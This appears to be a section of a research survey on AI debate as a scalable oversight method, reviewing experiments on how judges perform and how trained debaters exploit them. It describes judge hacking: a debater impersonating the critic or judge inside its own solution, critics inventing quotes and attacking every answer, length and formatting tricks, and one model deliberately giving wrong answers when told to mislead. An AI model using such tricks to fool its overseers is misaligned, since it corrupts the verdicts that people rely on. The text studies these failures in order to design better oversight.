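In the experiments that hid the story from the judge, a debater could help the judge just by quoting the right passage. A supervisor of very capable AI will often be able to read everything the debaters can but be worse at the subject, so a verified quote doesn't help and the supervisor has to follow the argument. The experiments in this section mostly test judges in that position. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, so the results show how well judges decide before debaters have learned to exploit them.

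### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared protocols on nine sets of two-answer questions. Three sets came with an article hidden from the judge. Five had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science. The ninth combined text with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and the consultant, and four models served as judges. All these models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

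The judge's instructions were to work out which debater was correct, "based on the evidence presented". As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, the debaters had a list of scoring criteria that was not in the judge's instructions.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but half the consultants had to defend a wrong answer. Beating the judge answering alone was harder, and debate rarely did so on the five text tasks without a hidden article.

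| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which were no more skilled than it was. They also suspect that models get a lot of practice at answering questions and very little at judging debates.

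They then looked only at cases where the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defended the answer that the model would have chosen. In consultancy, judges found a wrong answer about as convincing as a right one. In debate, they caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On the text tasks without an article, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who wrongly rejects an extra 5% of the correct answers has to catch an extra 26% of the wrong ones to keep the same accuracy.

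Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weaker judges may have followed their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. If so, telling a weak judge to check everything independently could make its verdicts less accurate.

### Position, length and tone

Judges also respond to things unrelated to the argument. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often preferred an answer because of where it appeared in the order, and did so more in debate than in other protocols. Running each question twice with the answers swapped made no significant difference to accuracy, so they concluded that a random order was enough.

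Randomising the order of the answers doesn't correct individual verdicts. If a judge picks the first answer regardless in one debate out of five, and is otherwise right 80% of the time, its accuracy falls to 74%. Randomising does stop debaters from exploiting the judge's preference, because they can't choose their position. Randomising who speaks first works the same way. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debaters who wrote at the same time and debaters who took turns. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had both debaters write at once because of earlier evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

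Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges favoured longer answers and answers the judges had written themselves. Debaters can choose how much they write, so they could gain by padding their arguments. Kenton and colleagues limited each turn to 150 words partly for this reason. A word limit removes the reward for padding, but it also restricts an honest debater who needs more room to explain.

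A preference for confident debaters is harder to deal with. Kenton and colleagues instructed all their debaters and consultants to sound "assertive", whether or not their answer was right, so the judge couldn't use tone to identify the correct answer. In one transcript, a consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996, when the correct answer was 2016. It said that the earlier victory was real but little known. Although nobody had told it to, the judge asked for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source. The consultant eventually named a program, Handtalk, but no opponent, and insisted that its main point was still correct. Despite the consultant's assertive tone, the judge ruled against it because of the missing details.

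### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues tested much newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver is given pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Programs are checked against hidden tests, and puzzle answers are checked against a hidden grid.

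On the programming problems, the judge decides whether the proposer's solution is correct and, separately, whether the critic was right to agree or disagree with it. The judge is also instructed to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem.

The table shows five pairings of debater and judge. The error columns give the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepted or rejected, first in consultancy and then in debate. The gain is measured in macro-F1.

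| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
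| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Where debate helped, it did so mainly by preventing judges from accepting wrong answers. In the first row, total errors fell 7.4 points, from 19.5% to 12.1% of verdicts, while macro-F1 rose 14 points. Macro-F1 makes the improvement look larger because it gives the wrong answers, only about a quarter of the total, as much weight as the correct ones. Many errors also remained. Opus 4.6 answered about 40% of the puzzles incorrectly, and Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of those answers even after a debate.

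### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from these five pairings which condition matters more.

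In one example where debate succeeded, a program was supposed to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes in it, including the node itself. The program treated the task as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root. The judge worked through this argument and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have reported that the task was impossible, and the judge rejected the program.

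In one failed example, the critic pointed out that a program's output for the input 0 was wrong and should have been 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule and actually printed 4, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

In the second example, the critic produced a witness, but the judge still got the answer wrong because it predicted what the program would do instead of running it. Running the program on 0 would have settled the matter. A rule that credits witnesses is therefore only as reliable as whatever checks them.

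This judge often stopped checking when it had a critic. In consultancy, 82% of its correct verdicts involved some real verification, compared with 31% in debate. For the judges that benefited from debate, the figure was at least 88% in both settings. Another AI model, Claude Opus, rated whether the verdicts involved verification, and no person has yet checked a sample of its ratings.

The successful judges hardly improved on their critics. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of what the critic's own opinion would have scored, so a supervisor could have got nearly the same accuracy by taking the critic's word. That would be unwise in training, where critics may have reasons to mislead, and these experiments provide little evidence about whether a judge can resist a dishonest critic.

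The critics were also free to choose a side. When Opus 4.6's puzzle solution was wrong, its critic agreed with it about half the time, so the judge heard two debaters supporting the same mistake. A critic who must always disagree would keep looking for a flaw, but would have to invent objections to correct solutions. Critics who could choose a side wrongly objected to under 2% of all solutions on the puzzles and between 3% and 11% on the programming problems, perhaps because a false account of what a program does is easier to make plausible.

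The gain also shrinks when the judge is stronger. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that played the debaters. Macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score in debate hardly changed. Debate's lead therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, which means the critic had mostly supplied skill that the smaller judge lacked.

### What rebuttals add

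Nearly all the benefit of the debate came from the critic's first assessment. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposed answer and that assessment agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the whole debate.

The later speeches swayed Qwen3-4B more easily, changing 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 from acceptance to rejection. Its total error rate stayed almost the same, because false acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of verdicts while false rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%.

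One-sided explanations had a similar effect on Opus 4.5. When it saw only the answer to a puzzle, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all answers and wrongly accepted 16.0%. After the proposer explained the answer, it wrongly rejected 2.5% and wrongly accepted 27.7%.

These results weaken the case for awarding the win to whoever refutes the other side, because that rule would mostly reward speeches that made little difference. But nobody had trained these debaters to use a second turn well, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that rebuttals would be useless in training.

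Some apparent errors by judges are errors in the answer key. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's false acceptance rate from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests. One task called for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge agreed, but the test accepted only nine. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

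### Stricter and simpler instructions

Elasky and colleagues also report something close to a direct test of strictness. Their usual instructions for judging code contain four demands:

- Trace the program on at least one example.
- Treat the proposer's defence of its own program as biased.
- Reject a program only if there is a specific input on which it fails.
- Lean towards accepting the program when in doubt.

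The third demand resembles a constructive winning condition, because a general argument that the program must fail somewhere isn't enough. But the researchers noticed that the judge sometimes met this demand by inventing a failing input. In one case, both debaters correctly said that a program worked. The judge claimed that the program overwrote the last item in a list, although the line above prevented that. The judge then traced one example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

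So they deleted all four demands and had the judges decide the same debates again. The table gives macro-F1 for each version.

| Judge | Protocol | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Consultancy | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Debate | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
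| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

The simpler instructions helped the smaller Qwen judge in consultancy, made little difference to the larger one, and made gpt-oss-20B worse in debate. Formatting may explain part of gpt-oss-20B's drop, since the software could no longer read 13% of its debate verdicts. In the first pairing, debate's original 14-point lead over consultancy shrank by about half, because the original instructions had lowered the consultancy score.

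Elasky and colleagues think that the original instructions pushed the smaller judge towards overruling correct proposers, but their error counts suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Under those instructions, the judge in consultancy wrongly rejected only 3.5% of all answers and wrongly accepted 16.0%. Even if the simpler instructions had eliminated every false rejection, macro-F1 would have risen only to about 0.73. It rose to 0.774, so false acceptances must have fallen as well. This is consistent with the last two demands on the list, which protect the proposer by making answers harder to reject, including wrong ones.

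The test doesn't vary strictness alone, because the four demands have opposing effects and were removed together. The researchers also don't report false acceptances and false rejections separately for the simpler version. A cleaner test would change only the demand for a failing input and run every input that the critic or the judge names.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People seldom have convictions about programming problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half the judges started with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. For instance, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing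 market.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of at most 100 words each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each person judged one debate. The judges had to say which statement they believed, not which debater had argued better.

| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
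| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but it looks larger than it is because the judges began below the 50% expected from guessing. Random answers after the debate would still have raised accuracy by almost 9 points. About 90 judges were in this group, too few to show that their accuracy of 57.6% after the debate is better than guessing. The judges in consultancy began 10 points higher and had fewer mistakes to correct.

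The judges' confidence helped somewhat in identifying correct verdicts. Of the verdicts from people who had read a debate, 61.3% were correct, compared with 74.0% of the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence. About a quarter of the verdicts were given with at least 85% confidence, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

Model judges could usually answer correctly before the debate, but it could lead them to a wrong answer. They scored as follows when given no instruction about what to believe.

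| Model judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, ended up no better than a coin toss.

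The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%. It raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the judge held the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the judge held the false one. Consultancy instead lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with the false one. These results probably differ because a debate always includes a case for what the judge already believes, while a consultant may argue only against it.

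Other models responded differently. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The judges were instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if given a strong enough reason, so some of these differences may reflect how each model resolved this conflict.

Panels of human judges were more accurate with more members when they decided by vote. Discussing the debate first barely changed their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven copies, minority judges who held the true belief gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held the false belief switched to the correct answer only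 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, minority judges gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time.

### Mediation instead of a contest

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the contest with a process based on human mediation, in which a third party helps people find what they actually disagree about. Two AI consultants start with different answers, one of them correct, and neither is supposed to try to win. In each turn, they identify the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns. A weaker judge, whose goal is to be correct, then gives the final answer.

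The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three collections of expert-level questions. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with mediation and 49.2% with debate. A judge guessing between the two disputed answers would score 50%, so debate gave these judges no useful help.

Mediation works by leaving the judge less to decide. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20%, and don't agree in the remaining 30%. A judge who accepts every agreement and guesses in the other cases will be right 65% of the time, even without understanding the arguments. Jiang and colleagues similarly prove that accuracy depends mainly on the consultants when they usually reach agreement.

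However, the mediated consultants differ from the debaters in two ways. They cooperate instead of competing, and they can change their minds. A contest that let debaters concede might achieve some of the same improvement.

The theory also requires well-calibrated consultants, but the published definition of calibration compares a consultant's confidence with the answer it chooses, not with the correct answer. A consultant that is 99% sure of a wrong answer and chooses it therefore gets a nearly perfect score. The claim that well-calibrated consultants seldom choose wrongly holds only if the score uses the correct answer instead. Consultants that are confident but wrong are also the most likely to hold out until the other consultant gives in.

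Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and mediation are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but mediation has an extra weakness. A dishonest consultant can talk the honest one into giving up the correct answer, and the judge then sees two experts who agree. In debate with assigned sides, one debater defends the correct answer to the end.

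## Judging criteria as a training reward

A judge who decides well on a fixed set of debates may decide badly once debaters train to win, because the debaters learn to produce the kinds of wrong answers the judge tends to accept. *Reward hacking* means raising a reward by exploiting errors in how it is awarded, and it is called *judge hacking* when the errors are the judge's.

The earliest training experiments used the questions about hidden stories and assigned each debater an answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* claims to be the first to make judges more accurate this way, and lists Anthropic's 2023 test among earlier attempts that produced no significant gain. But a debater with an assigned answer can't learn to give better answers. Newer experiments let one debater propose its own solution and measure how often that solution is right.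 This measure matters more to a developer than the judge's accuracy, because most users will see the trained model's answer without any debate.

### Training against a judge that never changes

Kenton and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in American school mathematics competitions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. One debate ran as follows:

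1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight independent verdicts.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of verdicts in her favour. Bob's is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Averaging smooths out the judge's random mistakes, but not a mistake it makes every time.

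For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob. In another comparison, they trained her directly on the correct answers, which gives a rough ceiling on performance. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who saw only her solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also saw Bob's critique | 74.7% |
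| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, although that is only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts track correct answers, declined steadily. With Bob, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training at that point.

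Without Bob, Alice learned to write her own favourable reviews. Her wrong solution to the problem about the secretary's letters, described earlier, includes the remark "Bob can't find flaws". By the time training was 30% complete, she impersonated Bob or the judge in about 90% of her solutions, and by 60% she did so in nearly all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

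A trick like this works on any problem, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why the reward from a judge carried over to new problems better than the reward from correct answers did. If so, even a few problems where hacking increases the reward could teach a model to hack on every problem.

The evidence comes from three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they say this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

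The comparison also doesn't control for training speed. Debate training used a quarter of the original learning rate to stay stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning might delay hacking as well as progress, and the paper doesn't report a baseline trained at the same slower pace. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Alice's solutions still showed none of the impersonation late in debate training.

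### Two criteria in one verdict

The judge must decide whether Alice's final answer is correct and also reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. The instructions warn that Alice may cite results that don't exist.

These criteria can conflict, so a judge can lose accuracy by following its instructions. Suppose the problem asks how many pairs of consecutive whole numbers consist of two perfect powers, meaning squares, cubes and so on of numbers greater than 1. Alice answers that there is one pair, 8 and 9, and cites Preda Mihăilescu's 2002 theorem that no other pair exists. Her answer is right, but the theorem is well beyond a typical undergraduate course and its proof is far too long to include. A judge that follows the citation rule will reject her solution, and the researchers will count this as a false rejection because they check only the final answer.

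The judge also has discretion over which results count as advanced, so Bob can argue about whether a given result qualifies. Alice's standard instructions don't mention the rule, so she can learn it only by losing debates.

The criterion about the final answer causes a different problem once Bob has found a flaw. In one debate, the task was to find the smallest possible value of *E* × *F*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive numbers and

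$$E = \frac{x}{y} + \frac{y}{z} + \frac{z}{x}, \qquad F = \frac{y}{x} + \frac{z}{y} + \frac{x}{z}, \qquad E + F = 8$$

Alice assumed that *E* could be as low as about 3.62, which gave her an answer of about 15.86. Bob objected that *E* can't equal 3.62. The judge confirmed this, then tried at great length to find the true minimum. It failed, and ruled against Alice on the grounds that a solution with an incorrect step is incorrect.

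The verdict was right, since the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97. But the judge was now judging the reasoning rather than the answer, and would have rejected a correct answer on the same grounds if Alice had reached it through a faulty step.

A better critique could have shown that the answer was wrong without finding the right one. The product is *E*(8 − *E*), which equals Alice's answer, 15.86, only if *E* is about 3.62 or about 4.38. Swapping *x* and *y* turns *E* into *F*, so if *E* can't be 3.62, it can't be 4.38 either. No permitted values give 15.86, so it can't be the minimum. Bob was told to find an error that changes the final answer. He claimed to have found one but left the judge to work out why it changed the answer.

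Kenton and colleagues don't test the two criteria separately. The judge's instructions include the rule about citations in every run, with or without Bob, and no run rewards Alice for sound reasoning instead of a correct answer. They acknowledge that their accuracy figures also wouldn't show when she reached a correct answer through bad reasoning. The study therefore shows that a critic can help under this mixture of rules, but not whether a stricter or looser rule would have worked better.

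### What the critics learned

Bob often agreed with Alice early in training but rarely did by the end, even when his instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He ended up behaving the same way when told to present the strongest evidence against her, because both versions of Bob were trained with the reward 1 − *r*.

This incentive grows as Alice becomes more accurate, because more of Bob's potential reward comes from false rejections. If Alice is right 75% of the time, persuading the judge to reject an extra 10% of her correct answers raises Bob's average reward by 0.075, while doing the same with her wrong answers raises it by only 0.025.

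Bob developed two main kinds of objection. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, and the judge found these objections convincing. He also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These complaints sometimes won him a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

Both kinds of objection work best on a strict judge. A skipped step is a defect in a proof, but it doesn't make the answer wrong. If the judge penalises such gaps, Alice has a reason to write complete solutions, which would make them easier to check. But she kept taking shortcuts, so the pressure did little to make her solutions more complete.

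Other objections were false. In one debate, Alice correctly found that *x* must be 64 or 1/4, and Bob claimed that she had contradicted herself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotes from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. A quote checker like the one in the story experiments would catch the invented quotes, since the judge has the whole solution.

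A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, produced worse judge hacking. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, for instance by calling it an incomplete proof. When it had two turns, it would agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, but the proposer's accuracy still rose.

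This is possible because the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The table uses invented figures.

| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| A critic attacks everything, with some success | 45% | 5% | 40 points |
| A critic attacks everything and always succeeds | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
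| No critic, and wrong answers come with fake reviews | 90% | 95% | −5 points |

In the second row, the judge rejects most correct answers but still gives the proposer nearly as much incentive to be right as in the first row. On an even mix of correct and incorrect answers, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. A supervisor who relies on the verdicts themselves would be worse off, but one who uses them only for training might see little difference. In the last row, the verdicts reward being wrong, which is roughly what happened to Alice without Bob.

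Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both debaters to mislead a weakened judge. Bob kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as without those instructions. At first she gave wrong answers on purpose, and once wrote that she "was supposed to give a wrong answer". She learned in training to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, because training can override a prompt more easily than a goal the model has learned.

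They say a key difference from their own experiment is that the concurrent one used easier problems. The Qwen model could already solve and criticise most of them, which they think is why the researchers handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. They don't say whether this made the hacking worse. For the concurrent experiment, the researchers also report only one run of each protocol, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

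### Limiting what the critic can write

The DeepMind study used a word limit to stop Bob from hacking the judge. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. If Bob always wins, Alice earns nothing whether she is right or wrong, as in the third row of the table above. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold text, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters.

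The limit also stops Bob from fully explaining a subtle error, even if a longer explanation would help the judge. The limit may hurt honest critics more than dishonest ones. Bob needs only a sentence to say that a step lacks justification, but may need a page of algebra to show that the step is false and that the answer depends on it. If he leaves the algebra out, the judge has to do it, as in the debate about *E* and *F*.

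A developer also has to choose the limit. They can measure Bob's win rate without knowing the correct answers, so they can easily spot a critic who wins nearly every debate. But a moderate win rate doesn't show that he is winning the debates he should win. Kenton and colleagues could check this because they had the answers. On problems without known answers, a developer might choose a limit that produces a balanced win rate but unreliable verdicts.

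### Rebuttals before a weaker judge

To test whether a weaker judge benefits more from debate, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its verdict to under 50 words, which left it little chance of solving a problem itself. The judge's MCC held up worst without Bob, better with his critique, and best when Alice could also reply. Her accuracy followed the same order, and when she could reply, it was nearly as high as in debates before the normal judge.

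In one of these debates, Alice solved the problem correctly, and Bob vaguely told the judge to look carefully at her calculus. She replied that the derivative was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge accepted her answer. But she also learned to write in capital letters and accuse Bob in her replies. Part of the benefit may again come from slower learning, because each added turn leaves less of the training for Alice's solutions.

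Rebuttals didn't help the normal judge in early tests, because its verdicts were already reliable without them. A rule that rewards refutation may therefore be more useful when the judge can't check the solution without help.

The judge's limits also affect what Bob can learn. In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob on solutions from a fixed Alice, using the correct answers. He learned to say whether a solution was correct reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Bob can evidently learn to recognise wrong answers that he can't persuade the judge to reject. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from.

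### Draws and other rules that didn't help

The researchers also tried allowing debates to end in a draw. Training with these debates did no better than training without a critic, and may have done worse. The researchers describe the tests as preliminary and don't say how they scored draws or when the judge could declare one. Depending on the scoring, draws can reward obstruction or discourage honest but risky objections, and it's unclear from the results whether either happened. The results are a reason not to assume that draws will help, but a better version still might.

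Another idea was to show the judge two of Alice's solutions and reward the better one. Alice learned to hack the judge faster this way, even though seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one might have helped the judge spot the mistake. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness, and direct comparisons let Alice learn those preferences more efficiently. This result counts against a rule that awards the win to whoever argues better.

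Kenton and colleagues also made Alice write in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They speculate that meeting the format took effort away from the mathematics. Requiring checkable steps can evidently make answers worse, at least when the trainer enforces them as a format and the judge remains easy to fool.

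Finally, they tried existing models as critics without training them further. This did no better than having no critic, so they concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found less reason to train the critic. It imitated training with *best-of-n selection*, generating many responses and keeping the one the judge scored highest. This method shows what a reward favours without changing the model.

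For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions, and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each. The judge gave each pair of solution and critique a probability that the proposer should win. For each solution, the critic favoured the critiques that led to the lowest probabilities. The proposer then favoured the solutions that had the highest probabilities against those critiques.

The team could adjust the strength of selection separately for each debater. If *N* responses are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-*n* selection picks the one at rank *k* is

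$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. If accuracy falls as *n* rises, the judge's favourites are worse than its average choice, which is a sign of judge hacking.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters, a smaller Qwen model as the judge, and 28 questions. Selecting solutions without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems. Adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on the programming problems and on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones.

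Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. The team also tried giving the proposer as much extra thinking as the critique and rebuttal would have used. Debate still did better on the first two tasks, but extra thinking did better on the proofs. So some of debate's apparent benefit can come from more computation.

These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's finding that untrained critics didn't help. But best-of-*n* selection only chooses among responses the model already produces, so the proposer can't learn a trick that works on every question. In long training, Alice has time to learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that selecting critiques might matter only once the proposer can beat an ordinary critic. Its method used too few questions to detect a small benefit anyway.

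The critics in these experiments also could not reason privately before responding. They often listed several flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding a real error, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. To save money, the team had the judge score each debate in a single step, without reasoning. The critics might have been more useful if they could have thought first and the judge could have checked their claims.

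### Training with the prover-estimator rewards

The rules described so far reward a debater based on the judge's verdict. Prover-estimator debate instead rewards the prover for finding claims that the estimator has given the wrong probability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models this way on reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY.

The experiments started with a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and later used versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. Each debate was about whether a given answer was correct. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged which claims were true.

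Neither debater learned much. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

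Guan and Hou conclude that the rewards in the theory don't translate into strategies that models can learn by ordinary training. They say the cause is structural and not just the size of the models, but their results don't establish this. Training a prover that can't write relevant subclaims doesn't test a rule for choosing among them, and the prover changed so little that it can't have learned to exploit the estimator. They also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. Even the 8-billion-parameter model, which took four days to train for 120 rounds, is small by current standards.

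The rewards also differed from those in the theory, where the estimator loses whatever the prover gains and a person judges only the smallest claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on its Brier score, measured against the stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims. That should make learning easier, but the protocol is supposed to work without those verdicts.

In the untrained comparison, some debates wrongly received a perfect Brier score of 0 because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability and so incurred no penalty. This error would have mattered more in training, because a model could get the best score by never giving a valid probability.

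Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem that prover-estimator debate was designed to solve. They propose first checking that the referee models agree with each other, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training it against the prover.
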